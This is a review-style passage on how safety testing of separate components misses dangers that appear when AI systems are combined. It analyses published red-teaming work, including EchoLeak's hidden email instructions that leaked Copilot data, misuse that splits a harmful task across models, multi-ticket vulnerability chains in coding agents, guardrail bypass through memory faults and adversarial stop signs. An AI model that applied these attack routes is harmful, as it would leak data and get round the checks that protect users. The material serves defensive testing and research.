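A team could avoid blind testing if it knew every minimal unsafe set, the smallest groups of capabilities that together reach something forbidden. Spera states that deciding whether a given group is such a set is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A coNP-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, because a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for all the others. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

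As stated, however, the result conflicts with the rest of Spera's paper. To check whether {m, c, s} is a minimal unsafe set, a program computes the closure of all three capabilities and finds the leak, then computes the closure of each pair and finds no leak. That takes four computations, and a set of n capabilities takes n + 1. Spera's own algorithm performs each computation quickly, so the problem can be coNP-complete only if every problem in coNP can also be solved quickly.

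Compiling the whole list of dangerous tool sets can be hard because it may be extremely long. Suppose a forbidden result requires ten steps, and each step has its own two tools, either of which can perform it. Then there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different minimal sets of tools that reach the result, and with thirty steps there are more than a billion. The number of dangerous sets can therefore support the case for limiting the design without the theorem. But a company doesn't need the whole list to check one product, since a single closure computation shows whether the product can reach a forbidden result under the known rules.

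### Restricting what the product can do

The simplest limit is to offer fewer combinations. If the company in the earlier example fixes five of its eight components at one approved version, only 3³ = 27 configurations remain, and the team can test them all. Customers lose some choice, and the company has to keep suppliers from changing the fixed parts without notice.

Separating privileges means that no single part of the product has all the permissions a harmful result requires. The office could let one agent read outside mail and another open confidential files. This works only if the separation also limits what the agents can pass to each other. If the mail-reading agent can instruct the file-opening agent, and a third agent can send the result, a message from outside could still cause a confidential file to be sent out. To prevent this, the office must cut one of the connections or take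 a permission away from the whole group, for example by requiring a person to approve each outgoing file.

A third kind of limit depends on tracking where data came from. The software labels the text of a stranger's email as untrusted and attaches the label to anything derived from it, such as a summary or a file name. A fixed rule then prevents labelled material from determining what the sending tool sends or to whom. The model may still follow an instruction in the email, but the tool won't carry out the resulting action. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, names FIDES and CaMeL as two systems that enforce rules on the flow of information while an agent runs. Such rules need reliable labels, but Richard and colleagues report that developers seldom record the origin of items when an agent stores them in memory.

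Because no set of limits is complete, this approach also relies on monitoring the product in operation. Richard and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's actions with a baseline from repeated runs, setting conditions under which test evidence expires, and making a named party responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They also warn that current practice is better at detecting changes in input data than changes in an agent's behaviour, and that a monitor that keeps adjusting its baseline can come to treat a slow decline as normal. They add that when someone corrects a false item in an agent's memory, other agents may act on their copies before the correction reaches them.

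### Checking the whole plan before it runs

In work presented at a 2026 symposium of the AI research association AAAI, Ahad and colleagues studied systems in which one model splits a request into steps and assigns them to other agents. In one of their scenarios, an employee asks for customer account data on a dashboard that board members can open on their own devices. The first step extracts the records, the second reformats them and the third publishes them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they publish personal data without the approval that company policy requires. Any attacker would be an ordinary user who submits one request and plants nothing in the system.

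Ahad and colleagues tested 14 scenarios in finance, information security and human resources, with requests worded by a language model. They counted the plans produced in ten scenarios (71%) as policy violations, although they report that each step had passed six kinds of safety classifier. They then checked the complete plans with a second language model, which had to cite the policy clause that a plan broke, and with a set of fixed rules about data flow. Together, the two checks flagged all ten violations and none of eight harmless plans. Ahad and colleagues conclude that checking plans before they run is "both necessary and sufficient" to close the gap.

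The perfect detection rate is partly circular, because the study counted a request as an attack only if the language model that checked the plan had classified the plan as unsafe. All 14 requests met the other conditions, so this check alone determined which ten counted, and it could not have missed any of them. Its verdict on the other four was uncertain, and the data-flow rules flagged three of those. If all four were real violations, the language-model check detected ten of 14. The result for the data-flow rules is more informative, because the definition of an attack did not depend on them. They flagged nine of the ten confirmed cases and none of the harmless plans.

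The claim about six classifiers also needs qualification. Only two of them decided whether a step passed. Another flagged 16 of the 42 steps in the 14 scenarios, but it also flagged seven of 24 harmless steps, so it barely distinguished between them. A fourth examined complete plans and flagged 11 of the 14, along with all eight harmless ones. These results show that the classifiers were useless for this purpose, but not that every check of single steps must be. When Ahad and colleagues asked a language model to look for violations in individual steps, it reported one in all 14 cases. The study did not measure how often that model would flag harmless steps, but the result weakens the claim that a plan-level check is necessary.

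Sufficiency is even harder to establish with so few cases. A check that wrongly rejected 30% of harmless plans would still clear eight in a row about 6% of the time. Under the proposed settings, the system would automatically block only plans that the checking model rated unsafe with a probability above 0.85, and would send borderline cases to a person. Four of the ten were above that threshold. The agents were also simulated, and Ahad and colleagues list tests on working products as future work.

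A check before the plan runs also cannot examine material that the agent has not yet read, and testing more scenarios of the same kind would not fix this. The office assistant's plan to read a supplier's email, look up the contract and reply is harmless, and the hostile instruction arrives only when the assistant starts reading the email. The study is best read as good evidence that a plan can break a policy even when the usual classifiers approve its steps, and as a promising first trial of one defence.

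### The limits need tests as well

Every limit adds a component or setting that can fail in combination with the rest. If the office adds a plan check that administrators can switch on or off, its ten settings become eleven and its 1,024 possible compositions become 2,048. The team then has to test whether the assistant stops or continues when the check is unavailable, and whether the "untrusted" label stays attached when the model paraphrases an email. If a person must approve outgoing files, the team should also measure how often that person refuses, since Richard and colleagues warn that approval can become routine as a system grows more reliable.

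Using a language model to judge plans requires particular care. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of such judges by up to 90%. They consider these judges better suited to exploration and sorting cases than to certification.

Ahad and colleagues took the sensible precaution of using a checking model from a different family than the planning model. When they asked the planning model about its own plans without further context, it flagged none of the 14. A company that copies this arrangement depends on the two models missing different mistakes. If a supplier later moves both functions to the same model, the check may stop catching the planner's mistakes, and a test of either function alone would not reveal the change.

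## What combined language-model systems show that component tests miss

Spera's theorem proves that safe components can make an unsafe product. Experiments and flaws in real products better show how much component tests miss in practice and which other tests would have found what they missed.

### A capable model and a willing one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, asked whether a person could get harmful work out of two models when neither would produce it alone. The person gives the difficult, harmless part of the task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy, harmful part to a weaker model that usually complies but lacks the skill to do the whole task.

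In the main experiment, the goal was a program that does a stated job but contains a deliberate security hole. There were 100 programming questions with three possible holes each, which makes 300 cases. The capable model wrote a sound program, and the weaker model edited it to add the hole. GPT-4 then judged whether the program worked and contained the hole. To check whether splitting the task was enough by itself, the team also had each model do both steps. The table gives the success rates for the five weaker models, alone and with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of three capable models in the study:

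| Weaker model | Alone, one request | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0% both ways, so testing it and Llama 2 70B separately would have missed nearly everything the pair could do. That pair had the largest gain, however. Mistral 7B and Mixtral each succeeded in about a quarter of cases alone, so testing either one would have revealed the risk, and Mixtral's gain of six points could be chance. The word "safe" in the title also needs qualifying, because most of the weaker models answered nearly every request, and the Llama models were safe only in the sense that they did the job badly.

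Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their use of an AI judge and AI-written questions is a limitation. Their experiment with image generators did not need an AI judge because the researchers labelled the pictures themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. In three sets of 100 requests for nude images, the combination succeeded in 14%, 30% and 54% of cases, compared with at most 4%, 2% and 12% for any single generator.

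The capable model never produced anything harmful in these experiments, so training it to refuse more reliably would not have helped. A test of one model shows what that model will do, but not how much it adds to the tools a person already has. Jones and colleagues want red teams to test models in combination and to repeat the tests as new models appear. A duty on products probably could not cover this misuse, because the attacker combines different companies' models, and a vendor could test every composition it sells without trying the attacker's. The models in the experiments are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

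### Three routine changes to one program

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies coding agents, which write and change software on request. The parts being combined are successive changes to the same program. In one example, the first ticket (a work request) adds a free-form field to user records, the second lets users edit the field, and the third fixes a bug that kept their edits from being saved. Each ticket looks routine, but together they let users store data of their choice in a place that later code might trust.

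The benchmark contains 199 such chains of three tickets, spread over ten web applications. Nine agents from six companies worked through them, starting each ticket with no memory of the previous one. A fixed program then attacked the finished application to test whether the vulnerability was real. Depending on the agent, 53–86% of the chains produced an application that the program could exploit, and the agents refused only two tickets in total.

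For incomplete chains, the corresponding rate is zero by design, because Steinberg and Gal kept a chain only if their reference version stayed secure after the first and second tickets and became vulnerable with the third. The benchmark therefore shows how often an agent will complete a vulnerability that someone has planned, but it can't show how often harmless changes add up to one.

When four of the agents also received each chain as a single request, they produced vulnerable programs in 0–20% of cases, because the Claude models mostly refused and OpenAI's models mostly wrote a secure version. Wording may explain some of this contrast. Steinberg and Gal describe the single requests as ordinary engineering tickets, but in the refusals they print, the models treat the requests as explicit demands for a vulnerability.

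Forgetting the earlier tickets explains only part of the gap, and an agent that remembers all three can evidently still introduce the vulnerability. Steinberg and Gal attribute about half of the gap to forgetting, based on runs in which the agents remembered all three tickets. The share is smaller in their figures for the four agents that also received single requests. Memory closed 35% of the gap for GPT 5.3, 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for GPT 5.4.

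Reviewing the three changes together worked better. AI reviewers told to do a normal code review approved about a quarter of the vulnerable programs. When five of them were told to look for attacks, they approved 3–18%. A small open model, also told to look for attacks, detected 88% of the vulnerable programs and objected to 4.6% of 608 real code changes. Even a standard scanner for dangerous code patterns flagged 87 of the 199 programs.

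These results give some support to Spring and Bawa's view that adapted tools within the usual process can be sufficient, provided the reviewer sees the accumulated change and not just the latest ticket. The results may be too favourable, however, because Steinberg and Gal selected the chains using reviewers with ordinary instructions. An insider who knew that the reviewer was looking for attacks could plan the tickets differently.

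### Chains of tools in published agents

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how common such flaws are, because it tested existing software: 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. Its program first looks for tools that can do something dangerous, such as run a command, and works backwards to other tools whose output could reach them. It then searches for a request that makes the agent use the whole chain, and checks whether hostile data at one end causes harm at the other.

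The program confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these flaws, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool.

Component tests might have caught some of the 302. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a fix to a software bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. A tester who examined only the last tool would see at once that it runs whatever it receives. ChainFuzzer's own search also begins by analysing single tools.

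When a tool is meant to run files, a test that flags it for doing so would have to flag every powerful tool. The tester also needs to know whether a file from an untrusted source can reach the tool, which depends on the other tools in the system. The main benefit of testing the combination here is that it shows which dangers an attacker can actually reach.

The counts also don't measure how often these applications fail in use. When the model refused an attack, the program reworked it and tried again, which raised the share of successful attacks from 18% to 89%. Reworking refused attacks is reasonable for finding flaws, but a typical user would not send such requests.

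### Defences that fail together

A company that finds such flaws may add defences, which are components too. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences against prompt injection, alone and in groups of up to four. With no defence, the agent completed 32 of 40 ordinary tasks, and attackers reached their goal in 13.3% of attacked runs. One group of four defences reduced the attackers' success rate to zero, but the agent then completed only two of the 40 tasks.

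Chen and colleagues compared each of the 38 failures with runs of the same task under fewer defences. They attributed 30 to interactions between defences and six to a single defence, and could not classify the other two. The agent had failed eight tasks without any defences, so the defences cannot be responsible for all 38 failures.

The interactions can be mundane. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence adds marks to outside text so that the model can recognise it. Another deletes anything that looks like a command, but skips very short strings. The marks made the title long enough for the second defence to inspect, and it deleted the word "Help". Running the two defences in the opposite order solved the problem. In another task, the marks altered a file's identifier, and the agent tried to write to a file that didn't exist.

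A security team that measured only attacks would have given the group of four defences a perfect score and missed the problem, which ordinary functional tests reveal immediately. The score was also misleading because attacks designed for this group succeeded in 8% of runs. They succeeded equally often against a group of two defences that had let the agent complete 31 of the 40 tasks.

That smaller group shows that combinations can also be better than their parts. One of its defences marks the boundaries of outside text, and the other restricts which tools the agent can use. Under the standard attacks, the agent completed 75% of its tasks with both defences, compared with 48% and 53% when each was used alone.

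Defences that developers train into a model can also conflict. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied two defences to a model in succession, for example by first training it against harmful answers and then training it to forget private data. They tested 144 ordered pairs across six models. In 57 pairs, the second defence achieved its aim but weakened the protection from the first.

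This count includes very small losses, but in 31 of the 57 cases the second defence reversed more than a tenth of what the first had achieved. One method of safety training showed the clearest pattern, undoing 19–72% of the earlier gain in all 12 cases where it followed a defence against stereotypes. Order also mattered, so a team that has tested two defences in one order can't assume the reverse order is safe. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once and do not offer the 57 as an estimate of how often such conflicts occur.

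Of the 144 pairs, 87 showed no conflict, so the claim in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) that "point defenses rarely compose" is too strong for these results. Merging whole models does not always damage safeguards either. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), ten merged models still answered almost no plainly harmful requests.

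### Faults in software and hardware

Tests of language models usually assume that the underlying software and hardware work. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for a product with three parts. The first rewrites users' requests, which tends to spoil carefully worded jailbreaks. The second is a guardrail, a separate model that screens requests and blocks harmful ones. The third is the model that answers.

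The attack combines three weaknesses. A software flaw crashes the rewriting component, so the request passes through unchanged. A memory fault then alters the guardrail's copy of the request, and the guardrail approves a different text from the one the answering model receives. A jailbreak then overcomes the answering model's refusal. An attacker with only the jailbreak would still have to get past the rewriter and the guardrail.

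Banerjee and colleagues tested whether 50 harmful requests could get past the guardrail. Between 72% and 94% did, depending on the kind of memory fault. They report an 82% success rate at the jailbreak stage, but they count a request as a success whenever an automated search produced an attack text for it, and some of those texts rarely work.

The rates for the whole attack, between 57% and 77%, are products of separate figures. For one variant, the calculation is 0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.75, where 0.973 is the chance of causing the memory fault, taken from earlier research. The calculation leaves out the chance that the rewriter doesn't crash. It also assumes that requests that pass the guardrail are just as easy to use in a jailbreak as the rest.

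*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) sensibly proposes that experiments on the separate steps of an attack should not count as an observation of the whole attack. By that rule, Cascade describes a credible attack route but does not show how often it works.

It also suggests a simple test. The answering model receives requests even when the rewriting component is down, because the designers treated rewriting as optional. A team can discover this through ordinary fault injection, by switching the component off and sending a request, without a hardware attack.

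### The n8n flaw

n8n is a platform on which more than 230,000 organisations connect applications and AI services into automated workflows. Some of these workflows start with a public web form. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, describe a flaw that they reported in these forms.

Suppose a form in n8n ends with the message "Thank you, Maria". n8n first inserted the visitor's name into the page as plain text. It then scanned the finished page for expressions, which are short pieces of code, and ran any it found. Treating the name as text was correct, and so was running expressions written by the workflow's designer. But if a visitor entered an expression instead of a name, the first step put it on the page and the second ran it.

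The flaw received a severity score of 9.5 out of 10, but *CVE-2026-27493 Detail*, its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes narrow conditions. The form needed an unusual setting that a designer had no practical reason to choose. The flaw alone exposed only data that expressions could already read. To run programs on the server, an attacker also needed a separate flaw in the barrier that confines expressions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27493* (2026), the official vulnerability record, listed no exploitation as of 26 February 2026. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the second step, which turned out to be unnecessary.

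An integration test could have found this flaw by entering an expression as the visitor's name. Security testers have long tried similar inputs on web forms. But the test would have found it only on a form with the unusual setting.

The failure is good evidence that two correct steps can be dangerous together. Because no language model was involved, it is weaker evidence that AI components need a new kind of test. Cohen and Fogel leave open whether their analysis extends to workflows that include a language model as a step.

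### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is much closer to the office-assistant example. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account.

An outside attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with company files and followed the instructions by placing confidential data in the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

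The attack bypassed several safeguards. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the email. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not catch one way of writing them. A rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch material from elsewhere on request.

The hole in the link filter was an ordinary component fault, and a test with every permitted way of writing a link would have found it. But the image loader and the Microsoft service worked as their designers intended, so functional tests of either one would have passed. To find the complete path, a team needed an adversarial system-level test, such as planting a hostile email, asking Copilot an ordinary question, and checking whether any internal data left the company.

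Microsoft's entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, fits this reading. It classifies the weakness as a failure to make output safe before "a downstream component" uses it, which is a fault in how components interact. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said nobody had exploited it. The company deployed its fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details in June.

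### How much component tests miss in practice

These cases show that testing components separately can miss serious dangers. They show little about how often such dangers occur, because most of the evidence comes from constructed scenarios. Steinberg and Gal kept 199 of about 400 candidate chains and warn against reading their results as a base rate for ordinary tickets. The ten policy-breaking plans in Ahad and colleagues' study also came from purpose-built scenarios.

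Suppose a company's coding agents handle 20,000 sequences of three tickets a year, and when a sequence could add up to a security hole, the agents produce it 65% of the time. If one sequence in 100 could add up to a hole, the company would get about 130 holes a year. If one in 10,000 could, it would get about one. MOSAIC-Bench's results are consistent with both figures, but the company would need to spend very different amounts on testing in each case.

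ChainFuzzer found flaws in 19 of 20 applications, which is the best available evidence of how common such flaws are. It is strong evidence that the problem extends beyond the laboratory, at least for open-source agents. But popular open-source applications are not a random sample of what companies use, and a flaw that a determined tester can trigger may never harm anyone. Neither EchoLeak nor the n8n flaw was known to have been exploited when its details became public. A study that followed a representative group of deployed products and counted both their failures and their uses would be more useful than another benchmark.

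The cases do not show that companies need a separate testing process. Running forty ordinary tasks exposed the clash between defences, and established kinds of integration test could have found the n8n flaw and the bypass in Cascade. Finding the path through Copilot required an adversarial test of the whole product, which a company could add to its existing system tests. In all these tests, somebody has to choose awkward inputs and settings and follow the result past the component that first receives them.

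## What driving systems show about component and whole-vehicle results

The language-model cases mostly concern dangers that component tests miss. Research on driving systems also documents cases where a component fails its test badly but the car still stops. A security team that relied on component scores could therefore spend time on harmless flaws and overlook dangerous ones.

### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

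By 2023, researchers had published several ways to print patterns on a stop sign so that a camera-based detector misses it. They had measured success frame by frame, on the detector alone. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how the same signs would affect a whole car. They filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector missed them in each of nine distance ranges. They then reproduced those rates in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and ordinary steering and braking controllers.

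In five pairings of an attack with a detector, the detectors missed the altered stop sign in 71.2%, 53.1%, 53.3%, 41.0% and 5.2% of cases. Yet the simulated car never ran the altered sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (about 40 to 56 km/h) in settings where it stopped for an unaltered one.

Part of the explanation is how the researchers calculated the component scores. The 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges, five of which start at 20 metres or more. In those five ranges, the detector never found a clean sign either, yet they supply 55.5 of the 71.2 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

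It also matters where along the approach the misses occur. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, so it has to register the sign before then. In the attack with the 53.1% score, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames a second. The car moves 0.67 metres between frames, which gives it about seven frames in those five metres. With Apollo's settings, the tracker registers a sign after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If misses are independent of each other, the probability of six in a row is

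(1 − 0.904)⁶ = 0.096⁶ ≈ 0.0000008,

or less than one in a million. The probability of four straight detections somewhere among the seven frames is 0.904⁴ × (1 + 3 × 0.096) ≈ 0.86, and the tracker may already have registered the sign from farther away.

Independence means that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. On a real road, misses probably cluster, because glare or a passing lorry can hide a sign for a second or more. In the most extreme case, the detector would miss every frame in this range on 9.6% of approaches and none on the others. The probability of six straight misses would then be 9.6%, more than 100,000 times higher than if misses were independent. The simulation can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because it discarded detections at random, which made the misses independent. Wang, Luo and colleagues also ran each setting only ten times. A car that ran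 the sign on 26% of approaches would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing ten without a violation.

### Small changes in the score, large changes on the road

The same team then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. The new patterns focused on the distances between where the sign first becomes detectable and where the car must start braking.

| Detector | Sign missed, original attack | Sign missed, redesigned attack | Car ran the sign, original attack | Car ran the sign, redesigned attack |
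|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Reaching the 10% in the last row required a further adjustment to the pattern. The average violation rate over these six settings rose from 0% to 72%, so the overall improvement of "around 70%" that the paper reports is in percentage points.

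The detectors' miss rates rose by only 17 to 21 points. In an intermediate version of the attack on YOLO v2, the miss rate rose by three points, from 71.2% to 74.2%, and the car ran the sign in nine of ten runs. Ranking the attacks by component score would also have put them in the wrong order. At 25 mph, an attack that scored 71.2% caused no violations, while one that scored 70.4% caused them in 40% of runs.

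The original result also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, the unmodified attack on YOLO v5 never succeeded against a car that braked at 6 metres per second squared. When the car braked at 3.4, the attack succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with the settings from Autoware, another open-source driving system. At the lower rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, and the detector rarely recognised the altered sign from that far away. Each composition therefore needs its own test, even when only the settings differ.

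Component attacks can be dangerous even without a redesign. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested a published attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian. Unchanged, it led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, ranging from 0% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed.

### What a car remembers

Some commercial cars have a safeguard that the simulated car lacked. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent models from major brands on the roof of a car park, past altered stop and speed-limit signs. They prepared each of three published attacks on two public detectors, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

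In 28 of the 30 cases, the attack failed in all three runs. The other two attacks succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to unfamiliar detectors. The published scores also didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest score, 89.8%, failed against every car, while the two that worked had scores of 18.9% and 46.1%.

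To look for an explanation, the researchers displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute, whereas an ordinary tracker drops a sign within about three seconds. These cars apparently store a sign until they have passed it.

This affects attacks that hide a real sign differently from attacks that make a car see a false one. Suppose the car has m separate chances to notice a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability x at each. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success are:

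- hiding a sign: xᵐ, because the attack must succeed every time
- faking a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ, because one success is enough

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of this model to measurements on public detectors, the success rates of three hiding attacks fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The method with the 87.1% rate also has a version that fakes signs. Measured frame by frame, hiding was about three times as effective as faking, but with memory in the model, faking succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. A company that adds memory to protect against hidden signs therefore makes its cars easier to fool with false ones, without changing the detector's own score.

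These adjusted rates are calculations, and hiding attacks were the only kind the team tried on actual cars. The results on the cars also fit the explanation poorly. The one car without the long memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Something else, perhaps better detectors, must protect some of these cars.

The tests may also make the cars look more resistant than they are. At 5 mph, a car has six times as long to detect a sign as it would at 30 mph, which makes the sign harder to hide. An attack that works half the time would fail three runs in a row one time in eight. The researchers judged success by the sign shown on the car's display, so they tested the complete sign-recognition function but not whether a car would brake.

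### Which component to repair

Ordinary errors can also disappear before they affect the car's movements. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, took 100 simulated drives that had gone well and added random errors to the output of one component at a time. The table gives the average share of drives that then failed:

| Component and size of error | Small | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
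| Perception, which locates objects (10%, 20%, 50%) | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Prediction of how other vehicles will move (0.1 m, 0.5 m, 1 m) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning of the car's own path (0.1 m, 0.2 m, 0.5 m) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

A half-metre error caused failures in 17% of drives when it was in the prediction and in 31% when it was in the planned path. Testing the two components separately would not show a company which error to repair first. The figures might be higher for errors that are always in the same direction, because random errors can partly cancel out.

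Finding crashes of the whole car doesn't always show which component to repair. Two existing search programs together produced 363 simulated crashes. The researchers could not trace 237 of these (65%) to a single component, typically because several components had made errors.

MoDitector is a program that searches for crashes in which only one chosen component has failed. It scores each simulated scenario by how close the car came to a collision and by how much more the chosen component erred than the others. It then varies the most promising scenarios and repeats the process. On average it found 216.7 such crashes, compared with 79.0 for the best of three alternatives. The comparison favours MoDitector because the alternatives did not search for such crashes.

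To check the diagnosis, the team reran each crash with correct output from the component it had blamed. About 89% of the crashes blamed on perception or prediction disappeared, as did all of those blamed on planning or control. But for planning and control, the "correct" output was to brake immediately, which might prevent a crash whatever its cause, so the 100% result is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

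MoDitector helps a company decide which component to work on. It is less useful for composition-level testing because it discards crashes in which several components erred, which are where interactions are most likely to matter. Wang, Cheng and colleagues plan to extend it to such crashes.

### Passing a hard case and failing an easier one

Tests of the whole car can also mislead. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) used simulation to check whether a car that passes a hard test always passes easier ones. If so, a team could test it only at its limits. They tested eight openly available autopilots. Four were modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning, and four were end-to-end, with a trained model that turns sensor data more or less directly into a path or a driving command. Each had to merge, change lanes and cross intersections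 while the researchers varied the distances to other vehicles.

All four end-to-end autopilots failed some cases that were easier than ones they had passed, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the scenario types where this happened. Of the modular autopilots, only Apollo had unsafe failures of this kind, in 3.9% of lane-change cases. The modular autopilots still failed often at intersections with yield signs, where all four failed 47.5–61.2% of cases and three of the end-to-end ones failed 60.3–71.5%. Li and colleagues chose many cases close to the limit of what a car can do, so these are not crash rates for ordinary traffic.

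Seven of the eight autopilots, including Apollo, also braked inconsistently. When Apollo started braking at 27.5 metres per second (99 km/h), it needed 26 metres more to stop than it did from that same speed after starting to brake at 30 metres per second. A successful stop from the higher speed therefore doesn't prove that the car can stop in the same distance from the lower one. More generally, passing a test is little evidence of how such an autopilot will perform in other cases.

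A car can also pass because the test never put it in a difficult situation. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed and can collide only if both are within five metres of the merge point at once. If their distances from that point differ by more than ten metres, even an autopilot that ignores the other car will pass. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to safety claims based on incidents per mile, because many of those miles may involve no conflict.

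### When the boundaries between components disappear

A fully end-to-end model has no separate detector whose output a tester can alter, and no separate planner to which a tester can trace a failure. In practice, many systems called end-to-end still have other components. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists nine open-source entries to a driving competition in the CARLA simulator. In six of them, the model can output a series of points for the car to follow, and a separate controller turns these into steering and acceleration. Some also have a rule that overrides the model. If the predicted path points too far away from the next GPS point on the route, the car steers towards that GPS point instead.

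When the researchers placed printed patches in the simulated scenes of three entries, some patches misled the model, but the controller or the GPS rule overrode its output. Patches meant to stop the car often worked across entries, while those meant to steer it off course needed more tailoring. Testing the model alone would have overstated the danger of some steering attacks. Earlier research had found that such GPS rules can also cause errors in ordinary driving, so a team should test the rule under normal conditions as well as under attack.

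Newer models combine vision, language and driving. They take camera images and sometimes spoken or written directions, may write out their reasoning, and produce a path for the car. *ICR-Drive* (2026) examines the effect of rewording an instruction. It argues for closed-loop tests, in which the car's movements change what it sees next, because a misread instruction can lead to further errors as the drive continues. A benchmark of separate questions and answers cannot show these later errors. According to *AD²* (2026), researchers have done very little closed-loop work on how end-to-end driving systems withstand attacks.

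*ReasonBreak* (2026) tested two versions of a driving model called Alpamayo. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases against version 1 and 48% against version 1.5. Attacks on the content of the written reasoning succeeded in 48–62% of cases against version 1 and 40–44% against version 1.5. Version 1.5 was harder to mislead but easier to slow down, so an update that reduces one weakness can increase another. These percentages count attacks that achieved their immediate aim, not crashes. *ReasonBreak* attributes the loss of safety to interactions between the reasoning, the path and the way the drive unfolds, which vary from one incident to the next.

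For systems like these, composition-level testing has to focus on the connections that remain: between the sensors or the instruction and the model, between the written reasoning and the path, and between the path and the controller or any overriding rule. The team can change one of these while keeping the rest fixed, and let the simulated car keep driving. It might reword "turn left after the bridge" or switch off the GPS rule. It can also check whether the car slows down when the model writes "slowing for the pedestrian". These tests can reveal a dangerous combination even if nobody knows which part of the model is responsible, but they are less helpful for fixing it.

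### From the simulator to the road

Evidence on attacks against whole vehicles is still narrow. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 papers, selected from 9,748 found in a search of publications up to January 2024. Thirteen studied attacks on perception, seven on end-to-end models, and one on prediction and planning. None studied attacks on the learned components that estimate the vehicle's position or control its movements. The review excluded papers that reported no failure of the whole vehicle, so it cannot show how often an attack fools a component without affecting the car.

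Most of the 21 used simulation, which is cheaper and endangers nobody. Simulation is good for comparing flaws, because a team can test each one with the same road, speed and traffic and repeat the drive hundreds of times. The resulting ranking still depends on the settings, as the braking results show. Simulation can't establish that a particular car is safe, because it includes only the delays, lighting and patterns of error that somebody put into it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign results as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware.

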